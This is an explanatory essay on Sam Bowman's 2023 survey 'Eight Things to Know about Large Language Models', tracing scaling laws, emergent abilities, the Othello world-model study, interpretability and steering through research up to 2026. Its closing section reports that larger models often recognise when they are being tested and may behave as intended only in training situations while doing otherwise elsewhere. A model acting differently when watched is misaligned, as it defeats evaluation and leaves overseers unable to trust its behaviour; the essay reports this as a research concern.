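# Sam Bowman's "Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models" as an introduction for newcomers and policymakers

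## What the paper is and whom it was written for

"Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models" is a survey paper by Samuel R. Bowman, a researcher in computer science and linguistics, on the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Bowman posted it on 2 April 2023, according to Jotwell, a site where law professors recommend recent scholarship. It is a preprint, meaning he made it public without waiting for peer review. OpenAI had released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023. Journalists, lawmakers and academics who had never followed research on language models now had to form views about them quickly. Legal scholars, for example, were trying to work out whether such systems infringe copyright, defame people or violate privacy. Bowman wrote for these newcomers and chose eight points he thought they would easily miss.

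At the time, Bowman was an associate professor of linguistics, computer science and data science at New York University. The Next Platform (2023), a trade publication on high-performance computing, reported that April that he was on sabbatical at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. His university page says that his research leave began in 2022 and that he spends most of it leading an Anthropic group on alignment (getting models to behave as people intend) and evaluation. He had worked on evaluation earlier, helping to create GLUE and SuperGLUE, two widely used tests of how well computer systems handle language.

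Bowman acknowledges funding from Eric and Wendy Schmidt (on the recommendation of the Schmidt Futures programme), the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and the US National Science Foundation, and free editing help through FAR.ai, an AI safety organisation. He says he used language models only to try out minor points of wording and framing. Readers may fairly wonder whether his job at a company that builds these models influenced which facts he chose, but no one can judge that until the paper's claims have been explained.

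### What a large language model is

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The network is a very long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters in 2019, and Google's PaLM had 540 billion three years later. Developers first train an LLM on large collections of text, then shape how it behaves. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers outside the field, uses the usual names for these stages, pretraining and post-training.

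In pretraining, a program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows, and adjusts each of the model's parameters slightly to make that token a little more probable. It repeats this on more text, which Bowman put at over a trillion words for some 2023 models. People don't have to label the text, because the next token is always the answer, and they don't write in rules of grammar or facts about the world. The model's ability to use grammar or facts comes from this training.

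Pretraining loss measures how badly the model does at it. For a text of N tokens the usual formula is

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, in view of all the tokens before it. Suppose the text so far is "I like to eat" and the model gives "bread" a probability of 20%. If the next word is indeed "bread", it adds −ln 0.2, or about 1.6, to the sum. If the next word is "rocks", to which the model gave one chance in a thousand, it adds 6.9. A model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of zero, which real text does not allow, because people do not write predictably enough. A loss of 1.6 means that the model is on average about as uncertain as someone choosing among five equally likely tokens. Researchers compute the figure on text that they have kept out of training, and lower is better.

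Loss averages a model's prediction error over everything in the text, from punctuation to chemistry. It can fall steadily while one skill, such as three-digit multiplication, stays absent for a long time and then appears. Several of Bowman's claims depend on this difference between average loss and individual skills.

The simplest way to get a text predictor to do something useful is prompting, which means writing the task as a piece of unfinished text. *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success* (2025) gives the example "The Italian translation of 'The cats saw the dogs.' is:". The best prediction of what follows is the translation, so a good enough predictor will translate, without any change to its parameters. Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI tested GPT-3 this way in 2020. They put instructions and a few worked examples in the prompt,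 where earlier researchers would have trained a separate model for each task. In principle, prompting works for any task that a user can phrase as text to be continued, but a model with a low loss won't necessarily do well at all of them.

Prompting doesn't make a model follow instructions either. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* includes a sample in which the prompt asks the model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 responded with more requests of the same kind, to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a six-year-old. It was working as trained, because a list of similar requests is a likely continuation when one appears on a web page, and pretraining rewards only likely continuations. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further, began an explanation about people going to the moon. Jan Leike,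 then head of alignment research at OpenAI, used the same request in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) to distinguish predicting the next word from doing what a user wants.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes the two parts of this further training at OpenAI. First, hired labellers wrote the responses they wanted to see to a set of prompts, some written by labellers and some taken from users of OpenAI's service. The researchers then trained GPT-3 on these demonstrations. This is called supervised fine-tuning, and it is essentially pretraining on a small, carefully chosen set of texts. Next, people ranked different outputs of the model from best to worst. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use such rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict what people will prefer, and then adjust the LLM so that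 its outputs score higher. The LLM now produces its own text instead of imitating examples, and the reward model scores that text, so the result depends on how well the scores match what people actually want.

The InstructGPT researchers pointed out that making a model bigger does not in itself make it better at doing what its user intends, which newcomers tend to find odd. A model gets most of its capability from pretraining and has to be taught afterwards to follow instructions. Bowman describes instruction-following as something "grafted onto" the model with highly imperfect tools.

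### The eight claims

In plain words, and as they stood in April 2023, the claims are these:

1. LLMs become more capable in a predictable way as developers spend more on them, even when nobody has a new idea. The money buys bigger models, more text and more computation.
2. Many important behaviours arrive as unpredictable by-products of that spending.
3. LLMs often appear to form and use internal representations of the outside world. An internal representation is a pattern in a model's activations (the intermediate numbers in its calculation) that carries information about something, such as the state of a game board.
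4. Developers have no reliable technique for steering an LLM, that is, for getting it to behave as they intend, whether by prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.
5. Experts cannot yet explain what an LLM does from its inner workings.
6. Human performance on a task sets no upper limit on what an LLM can do, although LLMs learn mainly from human writing.
7. An LLM need not express the values of the people who made it, nor those in the web text it learned from.
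8. A brief try-out of an LLM often misleads. A failure may come from the wording of the request, and a success may come from memory.

Claims 1, 2, 6 and 8 are about how capabilities grow, how far they might go, and how an observer can tell what a model can do. Claims 3 and 5 are about what happens inside the model. Claims 4 and 7 are about steering and values.

Some of the eight claims seem to contradict one another when read quickly. Bowman describes progress as predictable in claim 1 and unpredictable in claim 2, but the first is about broad measures such as loss and the second about particular abilities. In claim 4 he writes that developers cannot reliably steer a model, but in the text under claim 7 he writes that they have "a good degree of control" over the values it expresses. He means that they can usually move a model towards a persona of their choosing but cannot be sure that it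 will stay there in every situation. These two claims are consistent, but a reader who remembers only the headings will not see how.

The claims also differ in what it would take to overturn them. According to claims 4 and 5, there was no reliable technique for steering LLMs and no adequate method for interpreting them in 2023, so finding either one would make the corresponding claim out of date. Claims 6 and 7 are only about what can happen, so a single sound example is enough to establish each of them permanently. Claim 1 extends a trend and holds for as long as the trend continues. Claims 3 and 8 contain the word "often", which makes them vague and hard to refute. The paper states all eight claims in the same grammatical form, so a policymaker can't tell from that form which ones to check again a few years later.

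### How Bowman built the paper, and what he left out

Each claim is a full sentence that serves as the heading of its own section, so a busy official can take in the argument in two minutes by reading the headings. But a reader who does only this misses the qualifications. Under claim 7, for instance, Bowman immediately grants that a plain pretrained model tends to reproduce the values in its training text. The part of the heading about web text is therefore a claim about models after further prompting and training, which the heading does not mention.

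Bowman ran no new experiments. In the blog post announcing the draft, he called it a "slightly-opinionated survey paper", wrote that others had published all of the evidence, and asked readers in doubt to "cite them, not me". Newcomers should know that he helped produce some of that evidence, though this doesn't make it worse. Under claim 7 he relies on three papers he co-authored: the one that introduced constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to follow a written list of principles; a study of how models can correct their own biased output; and an experiment in putting human preferences into pretraining. Under claim 8 he cites his own 2022 article on the danger of understating what language systems can do.

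After the eight sections, Bowman adds a six-part discussion, which he says is more speculative in places and doesn't necessarily reflect widely shared views. He expects some well-known flaws, such as the invention of plausible falsehoods, to lessen considerably. He also expects commercial pressure to turn LLMs into agents, systems that pursue goals over many steps with some freedom in how they do so. He argues that developers have little control over which abilities their next model will have, and that the range of risks will grow quickly. On method, he says that failures on tests are hard to interpret, though some point to real weaknesses, and that the science of LLMs is immature, since many of its most cited papers have never appeared in a peer-reviewed venue.

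Bowman mostly keeps survey and opinion separate. He mixes them under claim 7, where he includes a fairly ambitious policy idea in a summary of technical results. He imagines outside standards bodies that would gather views on acceptable behaviour and turn them into constitutions that developers would be encouraged or required to adopt.

Bowman explains in the blog post why he wrote the paper. He welcomes the sudden attention from journalists, advocates, lawmakers and academics, and wants "the full force of government and civil society" involved in deciding what to do with the technology. He had also considered the title "Eight Ways that Large Language Models are a Weird Technology", which might have been better because it names what the claims have in common. Near the end of the paper, he remarks that existing work on AI policy and ethics often assumes that a system closely follows either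 its developers' intentions or the statistics of its training data. Newcomers are likely to start with one of the same two assumptions. Claims 2, 4 and 5 challenge the first, while claims 3, 6 and 7 suggest that the second is too simple.

According to the blog post, all eight claims should seem obvious to at least a large subset of the researchers who build and test these models, and all have good evidence behind them, though some remain controversial. A claim can be both obvious to these researchers and controversial because "a large subset" may be well short of everyone. The statement also relies on the opinions of people whom the intended reader does not know and cannot easily question. Bowman tried to address this by flagging the disputed points as he went, so readers depend heavily on how well he did so for each claim.

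Bowman deliberately sets aside whether LLMs understand language and whether words such as "know" or "try" properly apply to them. He argues that one can find out whether a system is effective, reliable or quickly improving without settling these questions. That argument works well for claim 1 but less well for claim 3, since the dispute over whether a model understands is partly about whether it represents the world. He also leaves out consciousness, sentience and rights, for much the same reason.

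The last question Bowman leaves out is whether rapid progress in LLMs is good and what anyone should do about it. He says the technical literature cannot answer this. The Next Platform approved of the absence of value judgements, and noted that he mentions the call for a six-month pause in AI research without giving his own view of it. He does, however, report a survey in which 36% of researchers thought it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and he writes in the discussion that future work will probably call for stricter standards of safety, security and oversight. He gives only one sentence to environmental impact, privacy, access and the concentration of power, which he lists as other ethical questions that the technology raises.

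## How capability grows, and what tests reveal of it

### What more computation buys

Claim 1 rests on scaling laws, which are formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. A simple one is

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

Here C is the amount of computation used in training, counted in arithmetic operations, and L(C) is the resulting pretraining loss. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited computation. The rest, A·C^(−α), is the reducible loss. A sets its size, and α sets how fast it shrinks as C grows.

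In an invented example with α = 0.05, ten times the computation leaves 89% of the reducible loss, and a thousand times leaves 71%. Halving the reducible loss takes about a million times the computation. These returns are poor but regular, and the regularity matters to Bowman because it lets a company estimate the loss of a model costing many millions of dollars before committing the money. The company trains a few small models and fits the formula to their results. OpenAI did this for GPT-4, using small models that together took about 0.1% of the resources of the final one. Fuller versions of the formula treat model size and amount of text separately, so a company can also work out how big a model to build on a given budget.

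Bowman's other evidence is the history of the GPT models. The original GPT could label simple texts but generally could not write coherently. GPT-2 wrote reasonably well, and GPT-3 was useful for a wide range of language tasks. He writes that the three models hardly differ in design, but that training GPT-3 took roughly 20,000 times as much computation as training the original. He grants that there were substantial innovations along the way, but says nearly all of them were in the engineering of large computer systems.

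Rogers and Luccioni (2024), in *Position*, a critique of common claims about LLMs, doubt that scale explains so much of the improvement. The best-known models grew in several respects at once. Google's PaLM had about 1,500 times as many parameters as its earlier model BERT and learned from well over 200 times as much text, so comparing the two can't show which change made the difference. Text quality, which is separate from scale, also matters, because cleaner and more varied text gives a model more knowledge. And when developers find an area where a model is weak, they often collect or write data for it, which looks much like targeted innovation.

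Patel and Han (2026) quantify this in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They took the published model designs and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of them, and compared the scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over those six years, better data raised scores as much as a 12-fold increase in computation would have, and better model design as much as a 3.7-fold increase. They warn that careful selection of text probably helps small models more than large ones. They also think design work mattered mainly because it made enormous training runs possible, a benefit that experiments with small models can't measure.

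None of this refutes claim 1 as Bowman worded it. His phrase "even without targeted innovation" means that spending is enough for progress, though other things may help too. Rogers and Luccioni are mostly attacking a stronger claim, that scale is all you need. To refute Bowman's weaker claim, someone would have to scale up an unchanged training method and find that the loss stopped falling.

The closest thing to a public test is the record of OpenAI's losses that its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Working with Tom Cunningham at the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to this record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, 7.1 times as fast. If computation grows at a steady rate, the formula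 above predicts that the loss should fall more slowly over time, because each tenfold increase in computation removes the same fraction of a smaller remainder.

So something other than steady scaling happened, but it is hard to say what. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* for a mundane explanation in which OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem, applied two years of ordinary research at once and caught up on computation. If so, the break reflects both delayed spending and innovation, and we can't tell from the curve how much each contributed. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be an artefact of measurement, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of text for the test. A scaling law predicts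 the loss from a given recipe and budget, but not when a company will change either of them, and extending OpenAI's line in 2025 would have badly underestimated progress in 2026.

In claim 1, the words "more capable" are a bigger problem than the words about innovation. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had nearly the same loss. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from post-training and from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives a starker example, in which GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly equal losses but scored 127 and 149 for capability. The research group Epoch AI estimates that new post-training methods allowed a model with about $20 million of pretraining to match one with about $200 million.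 These methods are innovations, but pretraining loss does not measure their effect. Anthropic's chief science officer Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss can be used to forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

Claim 1 therefore holds for loss but doesn't fully explain capability. Pachocki still thinks the newer methods mostly make use of intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a lot of data. He may well be right, but a policymaker who watched only spending on pretraining would have missed most of what OpenAI's models gained between 2023 and late 2025.

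### Skills that nobody forecast

Even for pretraining alone, predicting a model's loss is not enough to predict what it will be able to do. Bowman uses BIG-Bench, a collection of 202 tests of language models. Overall scores tend to rise with scale, but scores on individual tasks may rise gradually, jump, stay level, get worse or go up and down. Three-digit addition is a well-known case of a jump. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

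Two of the skills that made GPT-3 important came as surprises. One was few-shot learning, the ability to pick up a task from a handful of examples in the prompt, which researchers seem to have discovered only after they trained the model. The other was chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model does better on hard problems if it writes out its working. This was discovered several months after the public began using GPT-3. Bowman compares investing in a larger model to "buying a mystery box" because the company can be confident that it will get something valuable but doesn't know what.

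This is why Bowman thinks developers have little influence over their next model's skills. He adds that they have limited awareness of what a model can do when they are about to release it. GPT-4 could write programs, as OpenAI surely hoped, but at first it could also teach laypeople to prepare biological weapons, and OpenAI had to work hard to remove that ability.

The claim about influence now looks too strong. Epoch AI found that capabilities began improving faster around the time developers started using more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer. It found no speed-up on WeirdML V2, a test that allows only five attempts at writing working code and no outside tools, and suggests this is because developers had not focused their training on that setting. If so, developers have a fair amount of influence over which capabilities improve. The claim about awareness has held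 up better, since a company can only test for abilities that someone has thought of.

Less than four weeks after Bowman posted his paper, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford argued that the jumps are largely an illusion of measurement. Suppose that an answer is ten tokens long and gets credit only if every token is right. If errors are independent, the chance of a fully correct answer is the accuracy per token raised to the tenth power:

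| Accuracy on each token | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |

The model improves steadily in the left-hand column, while in the right-hand one it seems to have no skill and then suddenly acquire it. Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023) reports that the three researchers looked at 29 metrics and found no sign of emergence with 25 of them. The other four were all harsh in this way. The researchers could even produce a jump in an image model, where nobody had claimed one, by scoring it harshly.

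Jason Wei, who led the paper from which Bowman took his definition of emergent abilities, replied in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023). He writes that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and that partial credit for 37 is of no use to them. Performance on some tasks also jumps under smoother metrics. When models convert words into the phonetic alphabet, for instance, the loss on the correct answer has a sharp kink. A smooth measure would be valuable if it let researchers predict the score that people care about, but Wei had seen no substantial evidence that it could. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss on some evaluations from models that used less than a thousandth of the computation, but Wei writes that nobody could predict some other skills even from models that used half as much.

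Rogers and Luccioni object that this comparison is unfair. OpenAI knew in advance what it wanted to predict for GPT-4 and designed its training to make that predictable, but no one planned the BIG-Bench tasks that way. They add that researchers have tested too few model sizes to call an increase sharp, and that a larger model may do better simply because it has more room to learn material resembling the test.

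Their point about planning weakens Wei's argument but supports Bowman's. OpenAI could forecast a quantity it had chosen beforehand, but regulators worry about skills that nobody has chosen to measure. For the same reason, Schaeffer's assurance about human-level AI, that "we should be able to see it coming", does not follow from his result. A smooth curve gives warning only if someone is already measuring the skill in smaller models with a suitable metric.

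Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, object to the word "emergence". In the study of complex systems, it means that a system has organised itself so that a new, simpler description is enough to predict it. For example, engineers can describe flowing water by its pressure and total mass without tracking individual molecules. Such a change needn't be abrupt or surprising. To show emergence in an LLM, one would have to find new simplified representations inside the network as well as good performance, and a jump in a benchmark score is no evidence of such representations. This complaint about vocabulary is fair, and Bowman could have written "appear" instead of "emerge" without weakening his point.

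Claim 2 is that skills arrive suddenly and that nobody forecast them. The suddenness is doubtful as a general rule, since in many cases it comes from how the tests are scored, but the claim that nobody forecast the skills has held up. When OpenAI published its models' losses in November 2026, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote, in a post quoted by Mowshowitz, that no one on Earth had predicted which capabilities would arrive at which level of loss.

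People have forecast LLM progress badly even when told exactly what to predict. Bowman cites a contest from summer 2021, reported by the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt, in which professional forecasters had access to experts, plenty of evidence and a cash incentive. They predicted the best LLM scores on two tasks for each of the next four years. A year later, actual scores were already well above the consensus forecast for 2024. One contest with two tasks is weak evidence that people generally underestimate AI, and Bowman says he knows of no precise evaluation of experts' informal forecasts.

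Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd had expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026. They reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. But most forecasters, including Todd, correctly predicted no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

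These misses differ from the surprises over GPT-3. If forecasters keep erring in the same direction, they can correct for it, and Todd says his forecasts improved once he stopped assuming that the faster trend since 2024 would fade. No such correction would have helped anyone foresee chain-of-thought reasoning, because no one had asked about it.

### Why imitation sets no ceiling

In claim 6, Bowman argues that LLMs can outperform people even though they are trained to imitate them. His first reason is that LLMs learn from far more text than any person reads (though his footnote misstates how much people read), so they can combine knowledge that no single person has. His second is reinforcement learning, which needs no human demonstrations. He compares it to the methods that produced superhuman play at the board game Go.

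Predicting text also takes more than copying. A scientist writing a laboratory report can read a measurement off the instrument, but a model predicting the report's next token has to work out the number from the preceding text. This may be harder than anything the scientist did.

In 2023 Bowman had only modest evidence that LLMs could outperform people. They appeared to be much better than people at guessing the next word, and they did a few simple tasks more accurately than the people who had taught them. Results in mathematics have since settled the question. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, which Todd cites, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, until about 2054. In September 2026 AI seems to have solved one of the seven, on the Navier–Stokes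 equations of fluid flow, although formal validation could take several years. By October it had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. None of these problems had a human solution for AI to imitate.

Claim 6 is true and will stay true, but it is narrower than it may sound. Krakauer and colleagues observe that calculators have long been better than people at arithmetic without anyone calling them intelligent. A system can beat people at a task without having a mathematician's ability to explain more and more with a few ideas. The comparison with calculators is imperfect, though, because engineers built the procedures for arithmetic into them, whereas nobody built the solutions to those hundreds of open problems into a language model.

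### What a failure or a success proves

Claim 8 is the most practical of the eight for newcomers, who will probably form a view of LLMs by typing a few questions into one. If the model gets an arithmetic word problem wrong, that proves little about what it can do. Bowman's best example is that adding "think step by step" to the prompt made models succeed at whole categories of problems that they had otherwise failed. A model does a limited amount of calculation for each token. If it has to answer at once, it must reach the result within that limit, but if it writes out the steps, it can use each one to work out the next. The model already had the skill, and researchers call the search for a prompt or setting that brings it out "elicitation". Even a consistent failure by one model is poor evidence about another.

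A single success can mislead as well, because the model may have seen the question before. Rogers and Luccioni report that such contamination is widespread. A public index of it had 375 entries when they wrote. In three popular question-answering benchmarks, about 30% of the test items had near-duplicates in the benchmarks' own training sets. GPT models also scored higher on old tests than on new ones. Critics soon questioned GPT-4's reported place in the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, partly because of possible contamination. Bowman did not quite follow his own advice when he used GPT-4's exam results to support claim 1 without any such caution.

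In his discussion section, Bowman writes that positive results on well-designed measures are "much more reliable" than negative ones. This makes sense because a single setting in which a model does a task dependably shows that it can, whereas showing that it can't would require ruling out every prompt nobody has tried. He gives the handling of negation as an example of a failure that did seem, in 2023, to show a real weakness.

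Much depends, however, on whether a test is well-designed. Rogers and Luccioni argue that even a brand-new test may closely resemble something in the training data, and that outsiders can't check for this if the company keeps its data secret. They mention a 2023 study in which researchers wrote new test questions, checked them against public web data, and concluded that GPT-4 had a very advanced grasp of what other people think and believe. At least two later studies reached the opposite conclusion. Open mathematical problems avoid this difficulty, since no one can have put their solutions into the training data, but few skills can be tested this way.

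Tests can overstate a skill even without contamination. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, counts a repair as correct if it passes automated tests. A study in METR's *Notes* (2026) found that the people who maintain the software would reject roughly half of the repairs that passed. The agents had solved the task as the benchmark defined it, but the maintainers' standard was stricter. Test results are also harder to interpret when models recognise that they are being tested.

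How far to trust Bowman's rule depends on the decision being made. If a government wants to know whether a model could help someone build a weapon, one sound success is enough to cause alarm, and a string of failures is only mildly reassuring, because a determined user will keep trying new prompts. If a hospital wants to know whether a model can summarise patients' records, the failures matter more, because a busy doctor won't keep rewording the request until the model gets it right.

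## What happens inside the models, and how far they can be steered

### An Othello board inside a network

In claim 3, Bowman argues that LLMs often form and use internal representations of what a text is about, rather than relying only on the many word associations they have absorbed. Those associations alone might be enough to pass many tests. His evidence includes how models arrange colour words and keep track of objects in a story. He cautions that the LLMs of 2023 seemed to form and use these representations "only weakly and sporadically", though the signs were clearest in the largest and newest models.

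One of Bowman's examples is a board game, where a model's internal representation is easy to check because everyone agrees on what the right one would be. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT-style network on Othello. Two players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves shows where the discs are, but the reader has to work out what colour each one now is.

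The network received only such lists, with no rules and no picture of a board. Each of the 60 squares on which a player can move was a token, and the network had to learn that C4 is next to B4. It trained on 20 million games of random legal moves by predicting the next move. On new games, its first choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, against 93.29% before training. With championship games, of which the researchers had only about 140,000, training reduced the rate to 5.17%. To rule out memorisation, they removed every game that opened with C5, a quarter of all possible games, from the random training set, and the error rate was still only 0.02%.

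Next they looked for a representation of the board in the network's activations. They trained a probe, a small separate program, to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the activations, got more than 20% of squares wrong at every layer. A slightly more flexible probe got 1.7% wrong at the best layer.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that a probe this accurate could be working out the board itself rather than finding it in the network. It could recover the list of moves from the activations and apply rules of Othello picked up in its own training. But when Li and colleagues applied the flexible probe to an untrained copy of the network, it got about 25% of squares wrong. The probe was evidently finding something that the network had learned.

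Finally, the researchers edited the board by adjusting the network's activations partway through a game until the probe's readout showed a different disc on one chosen square. They then let the network predict a move. If it calculates moves from this board, its predictions should fit the edited position. They tested 1,000 positions that can arise in legal play and 1,000 that can't, which are the harder test because nothing like them can have appeared in the training data. Counting moves wrongly included or left out, the network averaged 0.12 errors per position on the legal set and 0.06 on the impossible one. Without the edit, its predictions would have averaged 2.68 and 2.59 errors against the new positions.

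Later researchers have strengthened the result. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, a 2023 follow-up on the same network, reports finding linear representations where the original linear probes had failed. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including Llama 2 and Mistral. They matched the models' internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy, without using labelled examples.

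### Whether the board counts as the world

The probes show that information about the board is present in the activations, and the edits show that the network uses it. Bowman makes a further claim when his heading refers to "representations of the outside world". Othello can't settle that claim, because the moves completely determine the board, so a representation of the board is equally a summary of the text so far. The network is also small and was trained on a single game, and Li and colleagues left open whether their result would hold for models trained on ordinary language.

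The best-known objection to the further claim is a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Williams (2025) retells it in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* Two English speakers on separate desert islands talk by telegraph. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually replies in place of one of them. Its replies may be sensible, but it has never come across a coconut and cannot connect the signal for "coconut" to one. Bender and Koller say a model trained only on text is in the same position.

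Bowman's colour example could support the reply that the inside of a model mirrors the world even if the model has never touched it. Similar colours produce similar activations, so the pattern among the activations roughly matches the pattern among the colours. Williams thinks this isn't enough, because such matches are easy to find. Distances between points in a frog's brain activity might happen to match distances between asteroids, but nobody would say that the frog represents asteroids. People use "turquoise" and "navy" in related contexts, so the model may be tracking how people use the words, and the match with the colours themselves would then be a side effect.

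Williams counts a match as a representation only if the model's processing depends on the match and the match explains why the model succeeds at its task. An experiment he describes gives some evidence of dependence. Researchers found that adding a particular set of numbers to the activations turned "Poland" into "Warsaw", and that the same addition could turn "China" into "Beijing", though it had no effect in 37% of cases.

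It is harder to say what counts as success. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone had heard, "Warsaw" would be the wrong answer to a question about the capital but still the right prediction of what people would write. Pretraining rewards only the prediction. Fine-tuning on human ratings can reward true answers, so there is a stronger case that models trained this way represent the world. Williams concludes that text-only LLMs may well represent the world, but researchers would have to show it case by case.

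Goldstein and Levinstein are more confident. They argue that LLMs meet all five conditions for representation that they take from rival philosophical theories, including carrying information, causing behaviour and mirroring the structure of the thing represented. They also reject the argument that a system trained to predict words can't represent anything else, but they leave open whether LLMs have beliefs and desires.

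Bowman's heading thus goes a little beyond what the Othello experiment can support. But for a policymaker, what the network's internal board represents matters less than the fact that the network uses it, which is why it could handle positions that no training game could have contained. The octopus objection also applies to fewer systems now. Bowman noted in 2023 that developers were connecting LLMs to images, software tools and interactive training, so text was no longer their only contact with the world.

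### Why reading a part is not explaining the whole

These findings are consistent with claim 5, that experts can't interpret the inner workings of LLMs. The Othello researchers knew what a board was and built a probe to look for one, so the probe would have missed anything the network was tracking that nobody had thought of. To explain an LLM, researchers would have to identify the knowledge, reasoning or goals behind a given output without knowing the answer in advance. Bowman wrote in early 2023 that no technique could do this satisfactorily.

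He gives three reasons. First, an LLM has hundreds of billions of connections and uses some of them many times on a single piece of text. Second, methods that at first seemed to give insight have often turned out to be severely misleading. Third, asking the model doesn't help much, because its explanation is also generated text and may not match the calculation that produced the answer.

Bowman writes that any precise explanation of an LLM's behaviour is "doomed to be too complex for any human to understand". This is a stronger claim than the "not yet" in his heading, and size alone doesn't justify it. A network might have a simpler description, as flowing water does. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire is hopeful about this. According to Africa (2026), in *David Africa's Shortform*, Cammarata found that about 90% of the neurons in one open model, Qwen3-32B, seemed to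 have one main function, and that only 2–4% looked like arbitrary mixtures. If that holds generally, researchers can at least start from parts that make sense. Africa calls it a working hypothesis for now.

Other researchers have built tools that put activations into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) use two copies of an LLM, one to describe an activation and the other to try to rebuild it from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so a description that omits too much scores badly. But training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers had to check their findings by other methods.

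Anthropic used this tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The model had been answering in Russian for no obvious reason, and *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* reports that the tool helped trace this to malformed fine-tuning data. Developers can act on an explanation like this, but it covers only one oddity in one model. More general methods have had less consistent results. Attribution graphs trace how features inside a model lead to its output. They work across several models but explain only a minority of prompts, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights July 25*. The "Jacobian lens" shows which concepts a model represents at its middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that noise from some positions in the text spoiled its readings, and they improved it mostly by discarding the noisy material.

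Two leading interpretability teams no longer make complete understanding of models their main aim. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, explains that his group at Google DeepMind now prefers problems on which it can measure progress with today's models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announces a similar change at Anthropic, largely because safety work needs usable tools within 6 to 18 months. Neither team has shown that full explanation is impossible, but no one has achieved it as of December 2026.

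Lindsey also gives a reason to think one of the difficulties Bowman describes is getting worse. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people have less of that reasoning to read.

### What "no reliable techniques" means

Bowman sets a high standard for "reliable" in claim 4. He accepts that prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning produce useful systems, but says they can't guarantee appropriate behaviour in every plausible situation, or even make a model *try* to behave appropriately within its abilities. Better training data may fix a model that gives bad medical advice out of ignorance, but teaching it more medicine won't help if it could already have given good advice and didn't.

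Bowman writes that larger models are easier to steer in some ways and harder in others. They have a better grasp of human language and concepts, so they are more likely to learn what their developers meant, and many control methods work better on them. But they are also better at recognising the situations in which they are trained. They may learn to behave as expected only in those situations and competently do something else in others, and recent models do often recognise when they are being tested.

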